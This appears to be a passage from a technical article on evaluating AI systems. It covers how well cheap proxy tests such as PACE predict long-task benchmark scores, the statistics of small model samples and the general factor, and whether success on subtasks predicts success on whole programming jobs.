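This is a less strict test of how well PACE would work on an unfamiliar model. Of the 14 models, 11 share a developer with at least one other model in the set, as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 do, so the regression has usually been fitted to data from a model closely related to the one it predicts. A harder test would fit the formula to older models and predict newer ones, as Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) did with 38 models in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*.

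### PACE's results, and whether they beat guessing the average

The table gives the leave-one-out results for a hundred questions. "Pearson" is the ordinary correlation between predicted and actual scores. "Correct pairs" is how often PACE picked the better of two models; random guessing would score 50%. The last column is for Lasso, an alternative method explained below.

| Target | Mean error (points) | Spearman | Pearson | Correct pairs | Lasso's mean error (points) |
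|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 83.3% | 8.62 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.09 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 78.5% | 2.82 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.23 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 85.4% | 3.53 |
| SWT-Bench | 5.12 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 90.1% | 7.77 |
| Average | 3.80 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 84.4% | 5.69 |

Song and colleagues estimate that getting equally good predictions from a random subset of the target benchmark would cost about 100 times as much. That figure covers only testing a new model. Before the questions can be chosen, every calibration model must answer the whole pool and have a score on the target, so the saving depends on reusing the chosen questions many times.

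Using more questions makes little difference. The average error over the four targets was 4.02 points with 25 questions and 3.30 with 400. The error rose slightly at 500, which the researchers attribute to overfitting on so few models. The number of calibration models seems to limit accuracy more than the number of questions does.

SWE-bench Verified has the smallest error of the four targets and also the weakest correlations. This would happen if the 14 models had similar scores, because almost any sensible guess would be close. Comparing PACE with guessing the average score would test this. Song and colleagues don't report that comparison, but their Lasso results come close to it.

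Lasso is a form of regression that penalizes large weights, so most questions get a weight of zero and drop out. On SWE-bench Verified, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.16 with the actual scores, so they contained almost no information about which model was better, yet their error was only 2.82 points. PACE's error was 2.09 points, about a quarter lower. The difference of 0.73 points is between three and four repairs out of 500.

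The researchers tried Lasso with five penalty strengths. Across all four targets, the strongest penalty gave a rank correlation of 0.00 and an average error of 7.49 points. A penalty that strong probably removes every question from the formula, so that it predicts the calibration models' average score for every new model. If so, PACE's average error of 3.80 points is about half the error from guessing that average. That would also mean that guessing the average on SWE-bench Verified would have missed by at least 2.82 points, since that was Lasso's lowest error there across the five strengths.

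PACE therefore probably beats the average on all four targets, but the margin may be small on SWE-bench Verified. An error of "about two points" is less impressive when the models' scores don't differ much.

This approach is also limited in which targets it can handle. All four sets of target scores came from the same harness, and Song and colleagues note that the method can't recover an ability that none of the cheap benchmarks measures. *EvalBuilder* (2026) similarly objects that proxies built from existing datasets may generalize poorly to new benchmarks that test other abilities.

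### Building new short tests

Researchers can also write new short tests of abilities they think long tasks require, instead of searching old benchmarks for useful questions. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues propose three such abilities, which they call persistence, dexterity and adaptability. Their tests are procedurally generated, meaning a program produces the items from a set of rules and can keep making new ones.

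A simple test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, correlated with SWE-bench at r = 0.95. Three other tests had correlations above 0.8. One test takes an agent only about ten steps, but its results correlated strongly with those of many evaluations that take hundreds. The researchers started from a theory about which abilities matter, so they were less likely to find a good predictor by luck than if they had searched through tens of thousands of questions.

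Brown and colleagues call these results preliminary. Their predictive model gave correct SWE-bench scores but with large error bars, and a wide enough range can contain the right score even when the prediction is poor. The correlation of 0.95 is the highest of several, so it is probably partly due to luck. The abstract doesn't give the number of models, so readers can't tell how precise that correlation is. With 5 models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.42 to nearly 1. With 20 models, the range would be about 0.88 to 0.98.

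### How precise is a correlation from 14 models?

Ranges like these are *95% confidence intervals*. If many researchers each drew a fresh sample of models and computed an interval in the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true correlation. The usual method is the Fisher transformation, which converts the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly symmetrical. For PACE's correlation of 0.61 on SWE-bench Verified, with 14 models, the steps are:

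1. Convert the correlation: z = ½ × ln((1 + 0.61) / (1 − 0.61)) = 0.709.
2. Find the standard error, which depends only on the number of models: 1 / √(14 − 3) = 0.302.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors in each direction: 0.709 ± 0.591, or from 0.118 to 1.300.
4. Convert both ends back with r = (e^(2z) − 1) / (e^(2z) + 1), which gives 0.12 to 0.86.

The true correlation could be weak enough to make the proxy almost useless or strong enough to make it very good. With 50 models and the same correlation, the interval would be 0.40 to 0.76. The highest Pearson correlation in the table, 0.80 for SWE-bench Multimodal, has an interval of about 0.47 to 0.93. The two benchmarks' intervals overlap so much that the table gives little evidence that PACE works better on one than on the other.

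Even these intervals are rough, and probably too narrow. The method assumes that the models are independent draws from some population, but many of the 14 are closely related. The leave-one-out predictions are also not independent of one another, because any two of the regressions share 12 of their 13 calibration models.

### Searching through thousands of questions

The Fisher interval is also valid only if nobody chose the test because of its correlation. Choosing the best of many candidates can produce a strong correlation by chance. If someone compared 44,238 columns of random numbers with the scores of 13 models, about 45 of the columns would have a correlation of 0.8 or more, positive or negative. A proxy test made from those columns would fit the 13 models' scores well but would be useless for predicting the score of a new model.

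Lasso overfit badly. When Song and colleagues fitted it to all 14 models, it reproduced their scores on SWE-bench Verified with an error of 0.00 points and a rank correlation of 1.00. In the leave-one-out test, the rank correlation fell to 0.15. PACE's fell less, from 0.94 to 0.67. PACE rates each question separately instead of fitting all the weights at once, which makes it less likely to fit chance patterns in the data.

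Readers of a reported correlation may therefore want to check whether the researchers chose the items again for each held-out model, as PACE does. If they chose the items once using every model and held models out only for the regression, the held-out models influenced the test, and the error will look too small.

### Narrow ranges and noisy scores

The correlation between predicted and actual scores depends on how much the models differ as well as on how accurate the predictions are. For a well-fitted line, it equals √(1 − (standard deviation of errors / standard deviation of scores)²), where standard deviation measures typical distance from the average. Suppose a prediction formula's errors have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Among models whose benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the correlation would be 0.99. With the same errors, it would be 0.55 among models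 whose scores have a standard deviation of 3 points.

This is why PACE can have a small error and a modest correlation on SWE-bench Verified, while a test with a correlation of 0.95 can still have wide error bars. With r = 0.95, the standard deviation of the errors is 31% of that of the scores, or about 6 points if the scores have a standard deviation of 20. With r = 0.61, the figure is 79%. Someone choosing between several leading models needs a test that works within a narrow range, and a correlation computed across weak and strong models won't show whether it does.

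Random error in the scores has a different effect. If a model's score changes from one run to the next, the correlation between two tests will be weaker than the correlation between the abilities behind them. The attenuation formula gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first test × reliability of the second).

For example, if the proxy test had a reliability of 0.80 and the benchmark 0.70 (both invented figures), a true correlation of 0.80 would appear as 0.80 × √(0.80 × 0.70) ≈ 0.60. An observed correlation of 0.61 would then imply a true one of about 0.82. Any error in the reliabilities carries over to the corrected correlation, which can exceed 1 in small samples.

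The corrected figure helps show whether two tests draw on related abilities, but it doesn't measure how well the proxy forecasts, because a forecaster has only the noisy score to work with. Better measurement, such as averaging several runs of each model, can help by making individual scores more reliable. The confidence interval stays wide, though, because there are still only 14 models.

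## Telling shared ability from mere correlation

PACE's hundred questions predict scores on SWE-bench Verified to within about two percentage points on average, although only 7 of them involve writing code. Song and colleagues report that 34 come from VisualWebBench, whose questions are about screenshots of web pages, and 29 from VisualPuzzles, a set of picture puzzles. Image questions are heavily over-represented, since they make up fewer than one in ten of the candidate questions.

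Song and colleagues attribute this to the coding questions being too easy to separate most of the calibration models. The mix therefore depends on those models as well as on the target, and with weaker models PACE might have selected more coding questions. SWE-bench Multimodal, whose bug reports include images, was assigned only 25 image questions, compared with 65 for the text-only benchmark. Song and colleagues still present the mix as a profile of the abilities each benchmark requires, which is hard to reconcile with their explanation.

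A model's score on picture puzzles can predict how well it repairs code because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at most others. We need further evidence to show that both tasks depend on a more specific shared ability.

### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general ability caused this. AI systems that do well on one test also tend to do well on most others. The shared component that causes this pattern is called the *general factor*.

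Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in its collection. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A proxy test that correlates with its target at 0.7 may have no special connection with it, because benchmarks in different categories often correlate about as strongly.

*Principal component analysis* shows how much of the variation in a whole set of tests is shared. The analyst puts every test on the same scale and then looks for the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first component. If every pair among K tests has the same correlation r, the first component accounts for

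(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

of the total variance. For 12 tests with correlations of 0.79, that is 81%. For 12 uncorrelated tests it is only 8%.

These figures are close to those in a real case. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the scores of 96 model configurations (models at particular reasoning settings) on 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. To see how many components were more than noise, Zhu compared them with components from random data with the same number of configurations and benchmarks. The first component had as much variance as 9.5 benchmarks, above the threshold of 1.8 from the random data. The second had as much as 0.9 benchmarks, below its threshold of 1.6, so only the first was distinguishable from noise.

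Other recent estimates of the general factor's share of the variance range from about half to 90%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts it at 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% for 19 models on 5 benchmarks, and gives 40–60% as typical for tests of people. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first component captures about half the variance in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the share depends on which tests and models the analyst includes. With five tests, it is at least 20% even if the tests are uncorrelated.

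Studies also disagree on the number of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes an analysis of 29 models that found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The comprehension factor correlated 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, so it overlapped a good deal with both. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts this result with another study that found a single factor, and notes that such analyses need a set of tests broad enough to cover the relevant abilities.

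### What might cause the general factor

A large first component doesn't prove that the tests draw on one underlying ability. Later models are usually better trained, so even tests of unrelated abilities will correlate if the sample includes both old and new models. As Epoch AI points out, models released far apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark.

An analyst can subtract the part of each score that release date predicts and repeat the analysis on the rest. When Krakauer did this, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu used factor analysis, which separates variance that tests have in common from variance specific to one test. The first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the confidence interval for the change ranged from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Release date probably accounts for some of the general factor,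 but we can't tell how much from this sample.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The difference matters for a proxy test because, in the contingent world, its correlation with a real task lasts only while developers keep improving the abilities behind both.

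Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent view in the second component, which was only borderline statistically significant. Models that score high on it are good at agent tasks for their general level but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which Epoch AI suggests reflects Anthropic's focus on agentic coding. If a developer improved coding while neglecting vision, a proxy that uses picture puzzles to forecast code repair could miss the improvement.

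### Removing general capability with a partial correlation

A *partial correlation* measures how strongly two scores are related once a third has been taken into account. Here the evaluator needs three scores for each model: the proxy, the target, and a measure of general capability based on other tests. If r(PT) is the correlation between proxy and target, and r(PG) and r(TG) are their correlations with general capability, the partial correlation is

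(r(PT) − r(PG) × r(TG)) / √((1 − r(PG)²) × (1 − r(TG)²)).

Suppose the proxy and target correlate at 0.80, and that the proxy correlates with general capability at 0.85 and the target at 0.90. The partial correlation is (0.80 − 0.765) / √(0.2775 × 0.19) = 0.15, so almost all of the 0.80 correlation came from general capability. If the correlations with general capability were only 0.60 and 0.70, the partial correlation would be 0.67, which would suggest that the proxy and target share something besides general capability.

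A result near zero is not evidence of a more specific link, but it doesn't rule one out. With 14 models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.15 runs from about −0.44 to 0.65. A high result can also mislead if the measure of general capability is noisy, because the calculation then removes too little of its effect. In the first example, if the measure had a reliability of 0.80, its correlations with the two tests would shrink to 0.76 and 0.80. The partial correlation would then rise from 0.15 to 0.49, even though the two tests hadn't changed.

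Krakauer removed the first component from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks and correlated what remained. Competition mathematics (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic (GSM8K) and short programming exercises (HumanEval) at 0.53. School arithmetic and the science questions correlated at −0.80. These differences suggest that some pairs of benchmarks share abilities that other pairs don't.

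Krakauer also reports that the remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and takes this as evidence that the general factor produced the original positive correlations. But the method makes an average of about −0.25 almost unavoidable. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the component, so each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero, and five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −1/4. Measuring general capability with tests outside the pair reduces this problem. The correlations between individual pairs may also be unstable. The correlation between mathematics and science was 0.92 among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 0.13 among seven released in the next six months.

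Researchers have used similar checks to find out whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) correlates models' safety scores with the first principal component of their scores on a set of capability benchmarks. A high correlation suggests that the safety benchmark mostly measures capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) also uses partial correlations to test whether agent-safety scores predict separately measured behaviour. Among 20 models, a combined score on two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, correlated 0.60 with success on simulated retail customer-service tasks. After controlling for that score, no safety score correlated significantly with success, and the strongest correlation was 0.23 in absolute value. With so few models, though, an observed 0.23 is compatible with a true value of 0.5.

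### Comparing abilities across methods

In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the *multitrait-multimethod matrix* to separate the effect of what a test measures from the effect of how it measures it. An investigator chooses at least two abilities and two methods, tests every ability with every method on the same subjects, and compares the correlations among the scores.

The table gives hypothetical correlations for debugging and planning, each tested with multiple-choice questions and with long agent tasks. The last three columns show three possible outcomes.

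| Pair of tests | Distinct abilities | Method dominates | General ability dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging, by both methods | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Planning, by both methods | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Debugging and planning, both multiple-choice | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Debugging and planning, both long tasks | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Multiple-choice debugging, long planning | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
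| Multiple-choice planning, long debugging | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), an ergonomics study, lists Campbell and Fiske's criteria. Two measures of the same ability should correlate more strongly than measures of different abilities, even when the measures of different abilities share a method. Each test's reliability should be higher still. Only the first outcome meets these criteria. In the last outcome, the multiple-choice debugging test predicts long debugging tasks well, but it predicts long planning tasks equally well, so the result doesn't show that the test measures debugging in particular.

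Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted this design to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Existing benchmarks don't pair every ability with every method, so the researchers grouped benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, such as reasoning or bias. They then compared correlations within and between groups, after dropping eight benchmarks that were saturated or had formatting problems. Among capability benchmarks, correlations between groups were often as high as those within groups, so reasoning and knowledge, for example, weren't clearly distinguishable. Safety benchmarks that shared a concept often correlated weakly with each other, although the researchers caution that a concept like bias may have several unrelated parts.

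In a regression on reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared answer format was a stronger predictor of the correlation between two benchmarks than a shared concept. When the benchmarks were divided into three formats, the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they were divided only by whether a language model graded them, the coefficient for format was 0.526 and concept had no positive effect. This is a particular concern for proxy tests, because a quick test usually has a different format from the long task it replaces.

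The same approach can show that a benchmark measures something other than its label suggests. BBQ is meant to measure social bias, but the average correlation of its accuracy score was 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the task is to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased, or only because it reasons badly.

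Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the general factor, which could be why the capability groups look alike. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) also uses a multitrait-multimethod matrix, but applies it to self-reported personality traits. Neither study measures several abilities with both a quick test and a long task for each, though that comparison would be most informative about a proxy.

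### Comparing errors item by item

Two models can have the same total score and fail on completely different items. Comparing their errors therefore provides evidence that their totals can't.

Suppose a proxy test has 50 items that require planning and 50 that require debugging. Model A passes 40 of the planning items and 10 of the debugging items, while model B does the reverse, so each passes 50 in total. Both also pass 50 of 100 target items. If A passes most of the target items that require planning and B most of those that require debugging, their errors follow the same pattern on both tests, which supports the claim that the tests draw on the same abilities. If each model instead passes 25 target items of each kind, the totals still agree, but the target doesn't show the difference in strengths that the proxy did. A real comparison needs many models, independent labels for what each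 item requires, and an adjustment for item difficulty.

Desai and colleagues used an item-level test that needs no such labels. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid 20% of the models' individual results and predicted them with two versions of item response theory. One version gave each model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate ability for each. They measured the accuracy of the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen wrong one. If the version with separate abilities predicts much better, the benchmarks probably don't measure the same thing.

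Using separate abilities instead of a single one raised AUC by only 0.011 on average for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, less than the 0.016 gain for pairs of reasoning benchmarks. The gain was 0.062 when one benchmark tested whether models refuse harmful requests and the other whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. Models that do well on one of these tend to do badly on the other, so a single ability fits both poorly.

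This method is better at showing that two tests differ than at showing that they share a specific ability. If general capability determines scores on both tests, a single ability will predict both sets of answers even when the tests have nothing else in common.

### Changing one ability and watching both scores

All the evidence so far comes from comparing existing models, which differ in many ways at once. An intervention changes one ability in one model and as little else as possible. The evaluator needs a model that can be modified, an unmodified copy, the proxy and target tests, and a third test of something unrelated. The evaluator runs all the tests, trains or impairs the ability, and then runs them again.

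Suppose a developer trains a model on planning exercises that appear in neither test. Its proxy score rises from 50 to 65, its target score from 30 to 42, and its score on an unrelated test from 60 to 61. This would be good evidence that planning contributes to both the proxy and target scores. If the target score had risen only to 31, the proxy would have measured an improvement that made little difference to the target task. If all three scores had risen by 12 points, the training might just have improved the model in general. Impairing the model's planning should lower the proxy and target scores without changing the unrelated one.

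*Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance* (2026) applies part of this design to language models. It perturbs them at several strengths and tracks how their performance changes in factual knowledge, language understanding and deductive reasoning, three dimensions that summarize the seven abilities judges used to describe the tasks. The experiment examines changes in a model's profile of abilities but doesn't test whether a short proxy test and a long task depend on the same ability. Song and colleagues report no intervention for PACE, so it is unknown whether better performance on picture puzzles would come with better code repair.

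Developers' training choices are also interventions of a sort, but uncontrolled ones. Anthropic's focus on coding may have produced the pattern Epoch AI found, but Claude models differ from their competitors in many other ways.

### When prediction is enough

Some researchers would call most of this unnecessary. Krumdick and colleagues argue that a set of tests meant to measure broad abilities should be judged by how efficiently it predicts performance on tasks the model hasn't attempted. Their method uses the general factor instead of removing it, and they expect its selection rule to favour items that reveal general ability.

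The general factor is useful for forecasting. Zhu predicted scores on each of four benchmarks of professional work and tool use from the other 11 benchmarks. A plain average of the 11 explained 77% of the variance, and a formula with three factors explained 81%. The extra factors improved the forecast slightly even though the four benchmarks didn't form a factor of their own and so, by that standard, measured no distinct ability. With another family of prediction methods, which were less accurate here, the extra factors made the forecast worse. A general index would mostly be enough for someone who only wants to know roughly which model is better at such work.

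Song and colleagues suggest similar uses for PACE. A developer could rank candidate models, follow a model's progress during training, or decide which models deserve a full evaluation. For screening, a correlation is enough if the new model resembles the calibration models, the differences between candidates are large compared with the prediction error, and nobody has trained the model specifically for the proxy. Mistakes must also have minor consequences. If the top five of 50 candidates go on to the full benchmark, a weak model among them wastes only one run, but a strong model that the proxy rejects may never be reconsidered.

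Using the proxy to follow one model through training is harder to justify. PACE's formula comes from comparing 14 different models, and a relation found across models may not hold across successive versions of one model. A week of training on code might improve repairs without affecting picture puzzles. Before relying on the proxy for this purpose, the developer should score several saved versions of a model on both tests and check that the scores rise and fall together.

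Accurate prediction alone can't justify a claim about what a model is able to do. A low score on picture puzzles is a poor reason to tell a customer that a model can't repair code, even if puzzle scores have predicted code repair accurately so far. Accurate forecasts also don't establish *measurement invariance*, the property that a given score means the same for different kinds of systems. A developer with a new kind of system therefore needs evidence about the abilities behind the scores or fresh results on the target task.

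## Inferring success on a whole job from success on its parts

A long job usually consists of shorter pieces, so an evaluator can test a system on each piece and estimate how often it would finish the whole job. The simplest way is to multiply the success rates. This is a useful starting point, but the estimate can be much too high or much too low.

### The product rule and the horizon residual

If a coding agent has to make four independent repairs and succeeds at each one 80% of the time, the chance that it makes all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. In general, if a job has n steps and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds with probability pⁿ. Even a small error rate per step can therefore make a long job likely to fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that gets 99% of its steps right. By this rule, that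 agent would fail more than half of all jobs with 69 steps.

Success can therefore fall steeply with length even when nothing about long work is especially hard for the agent. But suppose it completes all four repairs only 10% of the time. Compounding explains the fall from 80% to 41%, and something else has to explain the fall from 41% to 10%. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, call the unexplained part the *horizon residual* and define it with a natural logarithm:

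horizon residual = ln(expected success rate / observed success rate).

Here the residual is ln(0.41 / 0.10) ≈ 1.41. A residual of zero means that success on the parts correctly predicted success on the whole job, and a negative one means that the agent did better than predicted.

The logarithm turns a product into a sum, so the residual splits into one term per stage. Each term compares the agent's pass rate at that stage when it starts from a prepared checkpoint with its pass rate there in full runs that passed every earlier stage. If the four terms were 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the largest loss would be at the third stage, though the mistake that caused it might have happened earlier.

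### What the calculation assumes

Multiplying the stage results is valid only if the job needs every stage and the agent can't make up for a failed stage later. Each stage's test must also start from a state the agent would have reached itself. For example, if the agent stores user records in a valid but unusual format, testing the next stage from somebody else's solution doesn't show how well the agent would continue from its own work. The agent must have the same model, tools and instructions in the stage tests as in the full job. Time limits also matter, because four one-hour tests allow more work than a single one-hour run.

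Evaluators also need to multiply the success rates of the parts within each job before averaging across jobs. Suppose each job needs four repairs, and the agent makes every repair in the easy half of the jobs and 60% of the repairs in the hard half. Its average is still 80% per repair, but it would complete 100% of the easy jobs and 13% of the hard ones, or 56% overall. Someone who averaged first would expect 41% and find a negative residual caused only by the order of the calculation.

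The residual is also hard to measure precisely. If the evaluator tests stage i in mᵢ independent trials with success rate qᵢ, and runs the full job m₀ times with success rate P, the variance of the residual is approximately

Σ (1 − qᵢ) / (mᵢqᵢ) + (1 − P) / (m₀P).

With 50 trials of each repair and 50 full runs, the four repairs contribute 0.02 to the variance and the full runs contribute 0.18. The 95% confidence interval around 1.41 is then about 0.53 to 2.29, so the expected success rate could be anywhere from 1.7 to almost 10 times the agent's true rate. Extra full runs would narrow the interval most, but they are expensive and the evaluator wanted to avoid them. The formula fails if trials share tasks or random seeds, so Peng and colleagues recommend resampling whole tasks to find the interval.

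An evaluator can't identify the cause of a residual from its size alone, however precisely it is measured. The agent might have damaged the code with an early edit, lost track of its goal in a long transcript, or failed to check its work. The difference could also come from the test, for instance if the checkpoints reveal how to divide up the job. Peng and colleagues give an example from SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long programming projects. In 71 runs, an agent condensed its own transcript partway through, and none of those runs succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. Condensing may have caused the failures, or agents may have condensed their transcripts mostly in runs that were already going badly. To find out, an evaluator would have to repeat the runs and change only whether the agent condenses its transcript.

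### Three reasons why longer tasks fail more

Peng and colleagues distinguish three effects that usually occur together, and suggest a control for each.

| Effect | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| More steps | A job needs forty repairs instead of four, none of them harder than before | Measure success on each step and multiply |
| Harder steps | Long jobs contain vaguer requests and more obscure faults | Compare long and short jobs whose steps have the same measured difficulty |
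| Steps made harder by earlier work | A bad repair breaks code that a later repair relies on | Run the same step from the agent's own history and from a clean or corrected one |

Counting the steps in a job doesn't show how much they depend on one another. Renaming a hundred variables takes many steps, but a mistake in one doesn't have to affect the next. Changing a database and then every program that uses it may take only four steps, but each builds on the last.

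In an experiment described by Peng and colleagues, Sinha and colleagues used a simple artificial task to isolate how a model's earlier answers affect its accuracy at a later step. They kept the position of the step and the format of the history fixed and varied the number of errors in the earlier answers. Models were less accurate when the history contained more errors, so the content of the history mattered as well as its length. Programming benchmarks apply a similar control to more realistic work.

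### ChainSWE: repairing bugs in sequence

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) groups 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects into 100 chains. Nearly every chain has three bugs that affect overlapping code. The paper tests seven models in three modes. In the first, the agent starts work on each bug with the original developers' fixes for all earlier bugs in place. In the second, it keeps its own earlier changes but starts a new conversation for each bug. In the third, it keeps both its changes and the conversation.

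Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from correct code and 36.5% when they inherited their own changes. Harder bugs late in the chains can't explain the drop, because success from correct code rose along the chain. For example, GPT-5.5 starting from correct code fixed 61.2% of first bugs, 70.4% of second bugs and 75.9% of third bugs. When it inherited its own changes, it fixed 62.5%, 40.5% and 28.2%. The two rates should match on the first bug, when the agent has no earlier changes to inherit, and they nearly do.

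Long transcripts can't explain the drop either, because the agents started a new conversation for each bug. Keeping the conversation between bugs made almost no difference on average (36.9%). Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the state of the code.

Jin and colleagues also looked at 663 failures on second and third bugs. In 318 of them, the same agent had fixed the bug when it started from correct code. They attribute all 318 to accumulated errors, but they appear to have run each bug only once per mode, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

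When the authors could trace such a failure to one file, the agent had usually changed too little rather than too much. In one chain, the developers' repair covered five files, but the agent edited only the two that the bug report mentioned, and the missing changes caused a later test to fail. The authors acknowledge that the agent could not have inferred some of these requirements from the earlier report. In those cases, the failure is more a result of the test's design than of the agent's ability.

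The results are very different for whole chains. Agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains when they started each bug from correct code, and in 17.0% when they continued from their own earlier changes. The 20.0% is a fair estimate of the expected rate because it combines the results for individual bugs within each chain before averaging across chains. The horizon residual is only about ln(20.0 / 17.0) = 0.16.

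The parts predicted the success rate for whole chains fairly well, but they greatly overstated the number of bugs fixed. Both can be true because a chain fails as soon as the agent misses one bug. Any damage the bad repair does to later repairs then reduces the number of bugs fixed but not the chain's score. The overstatement matters for a project that benefits from each repair.

The chains aren't a random sample of maintenance work, because Jin and colleagues kept only those in which another model could fix more than half of the bugs when starting from correct code. No chain has more than five bugs.

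### SWE-Milestone: adding to a growing program

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested larger pieces of work. AI agents and human reviewers divided the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent addition or change to the software. Models scored over 80% when they started each milestone from the original developers' code, but the best model scored 38.03% when it had to work through the milestones continuously, building on its own code. On one project, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

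These scores aren't success rates, so they can't be used in the product rule. Each score is the harmonic mean of *recall*, the share of required new tests that the agent gets to pass, and *precision*, roughly the share of changed test results that are improvements. It is low if either is low. On the stricter measure, the share of milestones completed with every test passing, the best continuous result was 13.37%.

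Precision drops sharply if an agent breaks even a small share of the old tests. An average milestone has about 17 new tests to pass and 6,218 old tests that must keep passing. If an agent passed all 17 but broke 100 old tests, or 1.6% of them, its precision would be about 15% and its score about 26%. An unrepaired fault can also count against later milestones, so part of the gap between separate and continuous work may come from penalizing the same mistake more than once.

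Deng and colleagues found that agents kept adding features at a nearly steady rate as the work went on, but damage to existing behaviour accumulated. Testing each milestone separately would miss much of this accumulated damage, because each test starts with undamaged code.

### When multiplying gives too low an answer

Google DeepMind proposed a milestone method for estimating how often a model could complete a dangerous task when full runs rarely or never succeed. The evaluator divides the task into milestones, starts the model at each one with the earlier ones complete, and multiplies the pass rates. If a task has two milestones and the model passes each 5% of the time, it completes the whole task once in 400 attempts on average. A hundred full runs would probably all fail, but a hundred trials of each milestone take about the same computing and give an estimate with 9.5 times less variance.

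Researchers re-examined the method in 2024 by comparing its estimates with actual success rates on ten tasks, using 100 runs for each full task and each milestone. The estimates were generally accurate when a run had to complete every milestone in the planned order to count as a success. When only the final answer counted, the method significantly underestimated success. The actual rate fell outside the method's 97.5% confidence interval on seven of the ten tasks.

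Models found routes that the milestones didn't include. One solved a mathematics problem in marathons per hour instead of kilometres per hour. On another task, a model that failed an early step could still guess the missing result, with a 1 in 12 chance of being right. A model might also complete steps in a different order or solve one without reporting it. These routes matter because counting only the final answer is closer to how people judge real work. Leaving them out can also make the estimate too low, which is the more dangerous error when a model should not be able to do the task. The method is better suited to tasks such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, where it is hard to see how anyone could generate an address before creating the wallet.

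Agents can also recover from mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models this with three states: the work has no errors, has an error the agent can still repair, or has failed permanently. Suppose an agent makes an error in 5% of steps. If every error were fatal, it would have an 8% chance of completing 50 steps without permanent failure. If each unrepaired error instead had a 10% chance per step of becoming fatal and a 10% chance of being repaired, that figure would rise to 37%. Raising the chance of repair to 50% would increase it to 68%. The error rate is the same in all three cases, so a test that measured only the error rate would miss most of the difference.

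*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect in the same direction. Its agents work through chains of requests to simulated online services. Multiplying the pass rates of 20 separate subtasks predicted about 41% success on the full chains, but the agents achieved 74%. The 74% excludes a small group of chains that no model passed; including them lowers it to 61%. However, the grader checks only the final result and any earlier results that later work depends on, and successful runs typically made only 14 calls for the 20 subtasks. Part of the gap probably exists because agents skipped work that the multiplication treated as necessary.

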